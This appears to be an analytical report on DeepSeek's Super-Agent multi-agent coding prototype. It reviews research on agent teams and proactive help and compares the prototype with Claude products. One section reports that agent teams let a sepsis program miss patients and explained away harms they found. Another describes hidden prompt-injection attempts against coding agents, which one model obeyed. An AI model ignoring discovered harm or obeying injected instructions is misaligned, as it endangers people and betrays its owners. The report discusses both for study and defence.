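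The 3.99 yuan is a poor guide to what the prototype would cost to run for a month in a company with twenty developers. The reporter's repository had little traffic, while an agent that follows an active group chat has to read many messages that lead to no work. A busy team would pay for that reading as well as for the fixes.

The reporter's time was worth far more than the computing. At $60 an hour for a developer's time, the three minutes spent waiting for the lost requests cost $3, several times as much as all the model calls. The reporter then had to check the panel, the notifications and the database, find the fault in the source code, and post five reminders at the right moment.

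## Controlled studies of agent teams and unprompted help

Super-Agent relies on a central coordinator over separate agents and on unprompted help. Researchers have tested both ideas on other systems. None of the experiments below involved Super-Agent, so their results apply only to the extent that their agents and tasks resemble DeepSeek's. Most of the experiments included a comparison with a simpler arrangement, which the outside test of the prototype lacked.

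### One job split among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In a centrally coordinated team, one agent divides the task, directs the others over several rounds and combines their findings. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the software simply joins their answers.

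The last two columns of the table give each team's gain or loss relative to the single agent's average score.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Central coordinator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing GitHub issues | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
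| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while a second searches company filings and a third studies a firm's operations, without waiting for the others. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft takes a few steps that must be done in order, from looking up the recipe to moving the materials and making the object. In one example, the coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the third did anything necessary. The team's messages used up a budget that the single agent could spend on the task.

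Fixing GitHub issues is the task closest to Super-Agent's work, and the coordinator made almost no difference to it. Eight models each tried 20 issues under every arrangement, so the 3% loss with a coordinator amounts to two or three issues out of 160, which could easily be chance. The independent teams fixed about a dozen fewer. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, as most of the models did on these issues.

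The study also estimated how errors spread, using the agents' records to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. On an index where a single agent scores 1, coordinated teams scored 4.4 and independent teams 17.2. Kim and colleagues attribute the coordinated teams' lower score to the coordinator, which can catch a mistake before it enters the combined answer. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so the score of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The index also did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

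These teams all divided one task, whereas the Router hands out whole tasks. Five bugs in five files can be fixed almost independently, and each Worker has its own budget, so the losses in Minecraft are not evidence against giving separate bugs to separate Workers. The losses are a reason for caution within a Worker, because DeepSeek allows a Worker to start subagents or to be a team itself. The coordinator's advantage in catching errors may not apply to the Router, because it passes on Workers' reports without checking their code.

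*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tests a system that looks more like Super-Agent. A manager assigns parts of a programming project to "engineers", which work at the same time in separate copies of the code. The engineers test their own changes before the manager merges them. The agents had to write software libraries in one set of projects, Commit0-Lite, and reproduce the code behind research papers in another, PaperBench.

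With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team raised the average score from 53.1% to 59.1% on the libraries and from 57.2% to 63.3% on the papers. But the libraries took more than twice as long as with one agent and cost over four times as much, because the engineers had to wait for parts their own work depended on and the manager merged their changes one at a time. DeepSeek's faster completion times came from many separate tasks, so a company that gives Super-Agent one large project shouldn't expect the same speedup.

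When the engineers shared one folder instead of working in separate copies, and the manager only told them to keep out of each other's way, the score on the papers fell to 55.5%, below the single agent's. This directly supports the prototype's rule that every Worker gets its own directory.

The manager's choices also mattered. In one run on a library called minitorch, it never assigned a file that much of the rest depended on, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run it did assign the file, and the result passed 34.3%. A single agent reached 17.4%. Scores on the libraries rose between two and four engineers and fell at eight. DeepSeek's view that a lighter model can hand out the work is therefore plausible for unrelated bugs, but less so when one job depends on another.

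### Requests that collide

Both studies began with a single goal that the coordinator could divide sensibly, but a Router receives requests from different people who may not know about each other. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of such requests. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. An agent that has seen both requests can write one line of code that does both, but two agents that have each seen only one may replace the same line with versions that cannot be merged automatically.

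In 85 of the pairs, the two changes compete for the same code in this way. In the other 70, they have to work together. For instance, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure. GitHub can merge those changes without reporting a conflict, but the program then fails.

A single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 62% of the competing pairs and 86% of the pairs that had to fit together. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, managed 16% and 57%. Telling an agent that the other existed didn't help significantly, and letting the two exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right subjects, but they read messages late, didn't read them at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

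DeepSeek expects Workers that follow the same Thread to notice and resolve conflicts, but this experiment gives reason to doubt that they will do so reliably. The results are more favourable to the Router, which receives both requests and can give them to one Worker, the arrangement that did best. Mediratta and colleagues object that a central coordinator would become a bottleneck in a project with thousands of contributors, but DeepSeek's Router serves one team. The harder problem is that the Router doesn't study the code, so it may not notice the overlap.

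The percentages do not show how often a real team would have this trouble, because the experiment used only pairs that collide. It supports having all requests arrive in one place, and gives reason to expect less from subscriptions once the Router has sent two related requests to different Workers.

### Who checks the whole program

Agents can also each do their own part correctly and still leave a problem in the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

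No program could meet both the detection goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

The teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, a difference of 16 to 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Developers therefore can't infer how a model will behave in a group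 from its general ability or its behaviour when working alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers who were each given one module were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for the single agent than for the team. When the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

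That explanation is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. The labels also came from a language model that was given the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but it may still have been more likely to label behaviour as evasion in the bad runs.

The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, giving the reviewers special safety instructions, and opening a group chat, but none of these worked reliably. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system, or to report concerns to the manager, also failed to close the gap. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this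 brought the teams back to the single agent's range.

A Super-Agent Worker is in a better position than these programmers because it has a complete task and can test its own fix from start to finish. But the design doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for how ten separate fixes work together. Suppose one Worker changes how the restaurant program writes times, while another changes the kitchen queue, which sorts orders by that text. Both changes can pass their tests, and the merged program can still send dishes out in the wrong order. A person who reviews one pull request at a time could also miss the problem.

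In the study, having agents report to the manager did not fix the problem. This is especially relevant to Super-Agent, whose Workers report to the Router in much the same way. A team could instead assign one Worker to test the main version after each merge and let it propose changes anywhere. This would copy the safety lead's role, although nobody has shown that it works in Super-Agent. The study used only Claude models and divided one program into modules, so its findings apply to DeepSeek's design mainly where separate tasks meet.

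### Help that nobody requested

Most research on unprompted help covers assistants inside a code editor, which offer suggestions while a programmer works. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 18 computer science students each wrote three small programs with different versions of an assistant. One version answered only when asked. Another also stepped in unprompted, such as when the student ran the program or stopped typing. The third did the same but showed its activity with a visible cursor and kept its messages in separate threads.

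The students finished their programs in just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions. However, they understood each contribution faster when the assistant took the initiative, in about 19 seconds instead of 35.

The students also found unprompted help more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that waited, 4.6 for the one that stepped in, and 3.8 for the one that showed what it was doing. The students took up 53% of the assistant's 398 interventions. Its guesses about when someone needed help were least accurate when based on inactivity, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking.

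Six students worried about relying on the assistant too much, and several said they understood the code less well. One felt less ownership of the program as the assistant did more unasked. These are impressions from interviews, and the experiment did not test what the students understood. The assistant also ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days of ordinary work. Timing made a large difference. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions offered just after they committed a change, when they had finished a piece of work and were ready to look it over. They dismissed 62% of the offers of further help that came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, and one developer said such an offer felt like advertising.

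The 15 developers spent an average of 45 seconds on a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Part of the difference may be because people probably ask for help with harder problems than an assistant raises by itself. Two thirds of the developers thought the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but Kuo and colleagues did not compare how long the tasks took. Only 4 of the 15 rated the suggestions reliable.

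Unlike both assistants, when Super-Agent acts early it works in the background and reports when it has a result, so it doesn't take over the line someone is typing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cautions that findings about interruptions in live work may not apply to messages that people read later. A reviewer can finish another task before opening a pull request, and the developers in Kuo's study were most receptive at such moments.

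In other ways, an unrequested pull request could be a greater burden than a suggestion. A programmer can dismiss a suggestion with one click, but someone has to understand an unwanted pull request well enough to close it. The students saw the code appear as they worked, whereas the reviewer of an unrequested fix starts with finished code and has to work out the reasons for it. Second offers were poorly received, which suggests that the agent should not propose a fix again after someone closes its pull request.

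Both studies support DeepSeek's rule of keeping quiet until there is something worth showing, but neither supports the broader claim that unrequested work saves human attention.

### Text that misleads coding agents

Prompt injection is a further risk for an agent that works from other people's text. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text addressed to AI agents but hidden from people viewing the page. Most of what they found was harmless, such as a project's notes to its own agents. They counted 43 attempts to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests, about one in 3.3 million items.

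At that rate, a repository with 10,000 new items a year would receive one attempt every 330 years on average. But projects of six large technology companies received 44% of the attempts, and more than half of all attempts targeted agents that sort issues, review code or run automatic checks for a project. The count is a minimum because it leaves out misleading text that anyone can see.

The researchers then replayed the 43 attempts to five models, using simulated tools. Four models never carried out the instructions, while the smallest and fastest did so in 8 attempts, or 19%. None of the five was a DeepSeek model, and each gave only one response per attempt, so this figure can't be used to predict Super-Agent's behavior. The result is still relevant to choosing a lighter model for the Router, which reads messages from every channel and, in the prototype, can run commands.

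A list of permitted users would stop many of these people from giving the agent work. Thirteen of the attempts came from repository owners' own accounts, and 29 of the other 30 came from accounts with no connection to the project. But a job started by an approved developer could still include text from outsiders, and the list doesn't help if someone gains control of an approved account.

Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders before an agent reads it, and giving agents that read issues no passwords and no more access than their work requires. A Worker must be able to change code, which limits how much a team can restrict it, but the Router could work without the command line. The study supports the prototype's practice of checking senders in ordinary code, but it also shows why that check can't be the only protection.

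## Reported use, and the comparison with Claude Code

DeepSeek's developers have used Super-Agent longer than anyone else. According to the design article, the internal instance runs continuously and works every day on bugs, code reviews and DeepSeek Harness itself. The team's examples are the two screenshots, which show an unrequested fix and a task that moves between chat and GitHub.

The team doesn't say how many attempts the agent made to produce these examples, and 字母榜's detailed account of the article gives no success rate either. The same screenshots could appear whether developers merge eighty of every hundred unrequested fixes or only eight. Even the share merged would not account for failed attempts, which the agent does not report. To work out whether early action is worthwhile, other companies would need to know how many attempts the agent made, how many became pull requests,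 how many pull requests were merged, and how long the reviews took.

DeepSeek is also an unusually favourable place to use the agent, because its developers built the agent, wrote its policies, and wrote some of the code it repairs. They can probably tell quickly whether a fix is right, and they know which sentence in the policies to change when the agent picks up the wrong job.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that 65% of the code from the company's product team comes from its internal version of Claude Tag, a similar agent that teams address in the workplace chat app Slack. This figure measures the agent's share of the team's code, not its success rate. If the agent proposed 200 changes and the team merged 65 of them, while people wrote another 35 of the same size, the agent would have written 65% of the new code even though the team rejected about two thirds of its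 proposals.

### Users of the harness

DeepSeek first published user figures for DeepSeek Harness on 5 November. The harness had 1.54 million daily active users, up from 271,000 at the end of September and 429,000 a week later, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026). DeepSeek repeated the latest figure on X on 8 November, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (2026).

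Super-Agent can explain very little of this growth, since the prototype came out only four days before the count on 4 November. The desktop version of the harness, released on 29 September, is a likelier cause, because it made the harness easier to start using for people who don't use a command line.

Reports disagree on what the latest figure covers. Yicai Global describes all three figures as covering a week. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露* (2026) gives 1.54 million as the count for 4 November alone, and the September figure as a seven-day average. If that is right, DeepSeek compared a Wednesday with an average that included a weekend, which would make the growth look somewhat faster than it was, though it would still be several-fold.

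The count includes only people who use DeepSeek's official API, which lets software send requests to its models. It leaves out people who run the harness with another company's model, so the total number of users is higher. Many of the people counted may not be programmers. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) describes some of the plugins that DeepSeek chose to show: a workbench for people who make videos, a tool that turns articles into web pages, and a reader for scientific papers.

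DeepSeek also reported that users consume about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million each. Agents can use this many tokens because they reread their history at every step. In the recorded programming sessions behind the AgentX benchmark, the median input was 142,000 tokens. At that size, 60 million tokens is about 420 model calls, which is plausible for someone who runs agents for much of the day. The figure presumably includes cached text, and a few very heavy users may account for much of it.

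None of these figures is a count of teams that use the Super-Agent prototype. About 60% of active users have made or installed at least one third-party plugin, and there are about 35,000 such plugins. The prototype is also a bundle of plugins, but it comes from DeepSeek, so it wouldn't be among the 35,000.

The reports about lost requests are more direct evidence. By 5 November, at least three users had encountered or reproduced that fault, so a few people outside the company had installed the prototype and examined it closely. But nothing in the reports suggests that a team was using it for daily work rather than trying it out for a few days.

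Outsiders could in principle measure use by counting the pull requests that agents open on GitHub. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a page in an index of programming agents, finds none that can be traced to the harness, because it works under the developer's own identity. Super-Agent would be easier to track where a team gives it a separate GitHub account, as 雷峰网 did. But many companies keep their repositories private, and outsiders would need to know which accounts belong to agents.

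### Free software and paid tokens

DeepSeek gives the harness away and charges for its models. It launched the harness in August alongside the official version of V4-Pro and higher API prices, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Harness launches as open source rival to Claude Code*. The company plans an official plugin marketplace and a programme to support plugin authors, partly with free tokens. 凤凰网 quotes the company as aiming to make the harness the "operating system" of the agent era.

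Super-Agent suits DeepSeek's business well because it uses extra tokens to save people's time, and DeepSeek sells tokens. This doesn't make the design wrong, but DeepSeek has less reason than its customers to check whether a cheaper one would be good enough. Customers have some protection because the harness is open. Amplifying lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the providers whose models the harness can use, so a team that finds DeepSeek's prices too high can keep the software and change the model.

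### Which Claude product is the rival?

Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek released the prototype "as it seeks to challenge Anthropic's popular Claude Code". That fairly describes the competition between the companies, but Claude Code is not the closest match for Super-Agent. Claude Code is a harness and an agent for an individual developer, equivalent to DeepSeek Harness. Super-Agent adds a layer that serves a whole team and distributes work among sessions.

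Anthropic's nearest equivalent is Claude Tag, launched on 23 June, four months before DeepSeek's article. Each Slack channel has one Claude that everyone there can give work to. It remembers relevant information from the channel, replies in the thread where someone asked, and lets a colleague continue where the last person stopped. Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that "Claude Code, Cowork, and chat are very single-player", while Tag is for groups. Anthropic describes Tag as an evolution of Claude Code, so Bloomberg named the right family of products.

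The table compares the public prototype, not DeepSeek's internal instance, with the two Claude products.

| | Super-Agent prototype | Claude Code | Claude Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who distributes parallel tasks | The Router | The developer, or Claude in a project | People in the channel |
| Work without a direct request | In auto mode, if a team rule allows it | Scheduled runs and automatic reviews | "Ambient" behaviour and standing instructions |
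| Where it runs | On a machine the team keeps on | On the developer's computer or in Anthropic's cloud | As a service in Slack |
| Price | Free, plus model usage | Part of paid plans | For Team and Enterprise customers, with spending limits |
| Can users change the code? | Yes, under the MIT licence | Not offered | Not offered |
| Status | Research prototype | Cloud sessions generally available | Launched as a beta |

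### Running many tasks

Claude Code already lets one developer run many sessions. Its agent view, described in Anthropic's documentation, groups them by whether they need input, are still working or have finished. A developer can start a bug fix, a review and an investigation of an unreliable test, then do something else. The list removes much of the remembering that DeepSeek's team complains about, but the developer still has to start each session and notice when two of them concern the same bug.

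Anthropic has since moved closer to DeepSeek's design. On 30 November, it announced on its *Articles* page a beta of Claude projects for teams and large companies, in which a user starts one conversation and Claude runs the work in parallel threads. Claude therefore starts and tracks sessions, much as the Router does. Unlike a project, which begins with one conversation, the Router is meant to collect requests from several people in several places and recognise which belong together.

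Claude Code is well ahead of the prototype for work while the developer is away, because the prototype has no cloud component that could run it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, Claude Code's cloud sessions each run in an isolated environment on machines that Anthropic manages, and became generally available on 23 September. Railsware, a software consultancy, recommends combining them with Routines, a feature for scheduled runs, when a job should continue without the user's laptop.

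### Events and permissions

Claude products also respond to events. Code Review, which Anthropic introduced in March, sends a team of agents to examine every new pull request. In Slack, a team can tell Claude Tag to watch a channel and flag anything urgent. With "ambient" behaviour switched on, Tag also follows up on unresolved discussions that have gone quiet.

Anthropic's announcement describes ambient behaviour mostly as keeping people informed, while DeepSeek's internal instance tries to finish a fix before notifying anyone. A reminder takes seconds to read but leaves someone with the work. An unrequested pull request may save that person an hour, or waste 15 minutes if it is wrong. Teams could reasonably prefer either, depending on how often the agent's fixes are good.

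"Auto mode" means different things in DeepSeek's prototype and Claude Code. In the prototype, it lets the agent accept jobs that nobody explicitly gave it. In Claude Code, it affects how often the agent must stop for permission during a job the user has already started. Anthropic made its version the default for most paid plans in August, while DeepSeek leaves its own off.

Claude Tag also clearly defines where one agent's memory ends, which DeepSeek leaves open. Administrators decide which tools and information Claude can use in each channel, and its memories stay within those limits. Claude in the sales channels doesn't pass what it has learned to Claude in the engineering channels. Administrators can also see a log of what Claude did and who requested each task.

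This separation reduces continuity. If a large customer tells the sales team that its receipts show the wrong time, the engineering Claude won't connect the complaint with the bug it is fixing unless someone passes it on. DeepSeek's single Router could make the connection, but its shared memory creates a privacy risk. Anthropic leaves this choice to the administrator, which is probably right for a large company. A team of six that shares everything anyway benefits less from the separation.

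### Who reviews the extra code

Anthropic's experience supports DeepSeek's view that human attention is becoming the limit. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that code output per engineer has tripled in a year. It says that review became a bottleneck and that customers report many pull requests get a quick skim instead of a careful reading. These are a vendor's statements in an advertisement for a review product, but if everyone writes three times as much code and has the same hours for reading it, each change gets a third of the time.

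DeepSeek's Super-Agent prototype handles the sessions, so people have less to attend to before the review, and by default it leaves merging to them. Anthropic, by contrast, is automating part of the review as well. On 23 November it introduced Claude Ship, which can review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows.

Suppose a team receives thirty pull requests a day and can read ten carefully. If its policy lets Ship approve twenty small ones, people have time to read the other ten, but nobody reads the twenty. A policy based on size would probably let through the small receipt fix that leaves the refund slips wrong. An automatic reviewer might catch this, but if it uses the same model as the agent that wrote the fix, it may well miss the same error.

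### Support

A company that pays for Claude Code can expect Anthropic to maintain it. DeepSeek does not promise to maintain Super-Agent, which is a research prototype, and it did not respond to the reports of lost requests for at least a month.

The open licence partly makes up for this. Users found the cause in the code and wrote a patch, which customers of a closed service can't do. But this helps only teams with a programmer who has the time and skill to maintain an agent, and the agent was meant to save that programmer's time. Several of Anthropic's closest equivalents aren't finished products either. Tag and projects both began as betas, and Code Review began as a research preview.

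### Claude Duet and personal assistants

DeepSeek's team thinks always-running personal assistants could share Super-Agent's architecture. Such assistants were appearing as the team wrote its design article. Anthropic opened a research preview of one, Claude Duet, on 21 October, ten days before the article was published. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes Duet as an attempt to secure a place in people's daily routines.

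Duet works for one person, across email, calendars and other services, and presents everything in a single thread. In an example on Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page, the user runs a café chain and is about to open a new café. Duet has filled in the county's health permit form and asks the user to approve the $640 fee. Once the user agrees, Duet pays the fee and moves on to the inspection. It has also drafted refunds for 27 wrong deliveries over the weekend.

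A programming agent can do a whole job in a separate copy of the code and ask for approval once, at the end. An assistant running an errand has to stop partway and ask, because the county, for example, won't schedule an inspection until someone has paid the fee. But approving a fee takes one glance, whereas reviewing a pull request may take half an hour. An assistant could therefore interrupt its user five times a day and still take up less attention than an agent that submits one large change.

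Duet is not an alternative for a team that wants its bugs fixed. It was available only in the United States, to subscribers of two individual plans, and its page still invited people to join a waiting list. It is relevant to Super-Agent because it suggests that other companies also want users to deal with tasks instead of sessions.

### Separating the harness from the model

No head-to-head test of Super-Agent and Claude Code is known, and a simple one would be hard to interpret. If Claude Code with a Claude model fixed 40 of 50 bugs and Super-Agent with V4-Pro fixed 30, the better model could account for the whole difference. Super-Agent's way of distributing work might even have raised its score.

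Developers can separate the two because both harnesses accept other models. Composio ran Claude Code with DeepSeek's V4 Flash in its comparison of eight harnesses. DeepSeek Harness can use Claude, and the prototype runs on that harness, so a team should be able to give the prototype's Workers a Claude model. 雷峰网 used only DeepSeek's models, so it didn't test this.

A fair comparison would therefore test each system with each company's model, for four combinations in total. If Super-Agent with Claude also fixed 40 bugs, the model would explain the gap. If it still fixed 30, the cause would more likely be the harness or how the Router passed on the requests.

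To test the main purpose of the design, the testers would have to record how many minutes people spent assigning work, answering questions and reviewing the results, as well as how many bugs were fixed. They would have to send in the requests over a working day, from several people and in several places, with a few duplicates and changes of mind among them. Claude Code might fix just as many bugs but take up more of its users' time if they had to spend the day moving between sessions.
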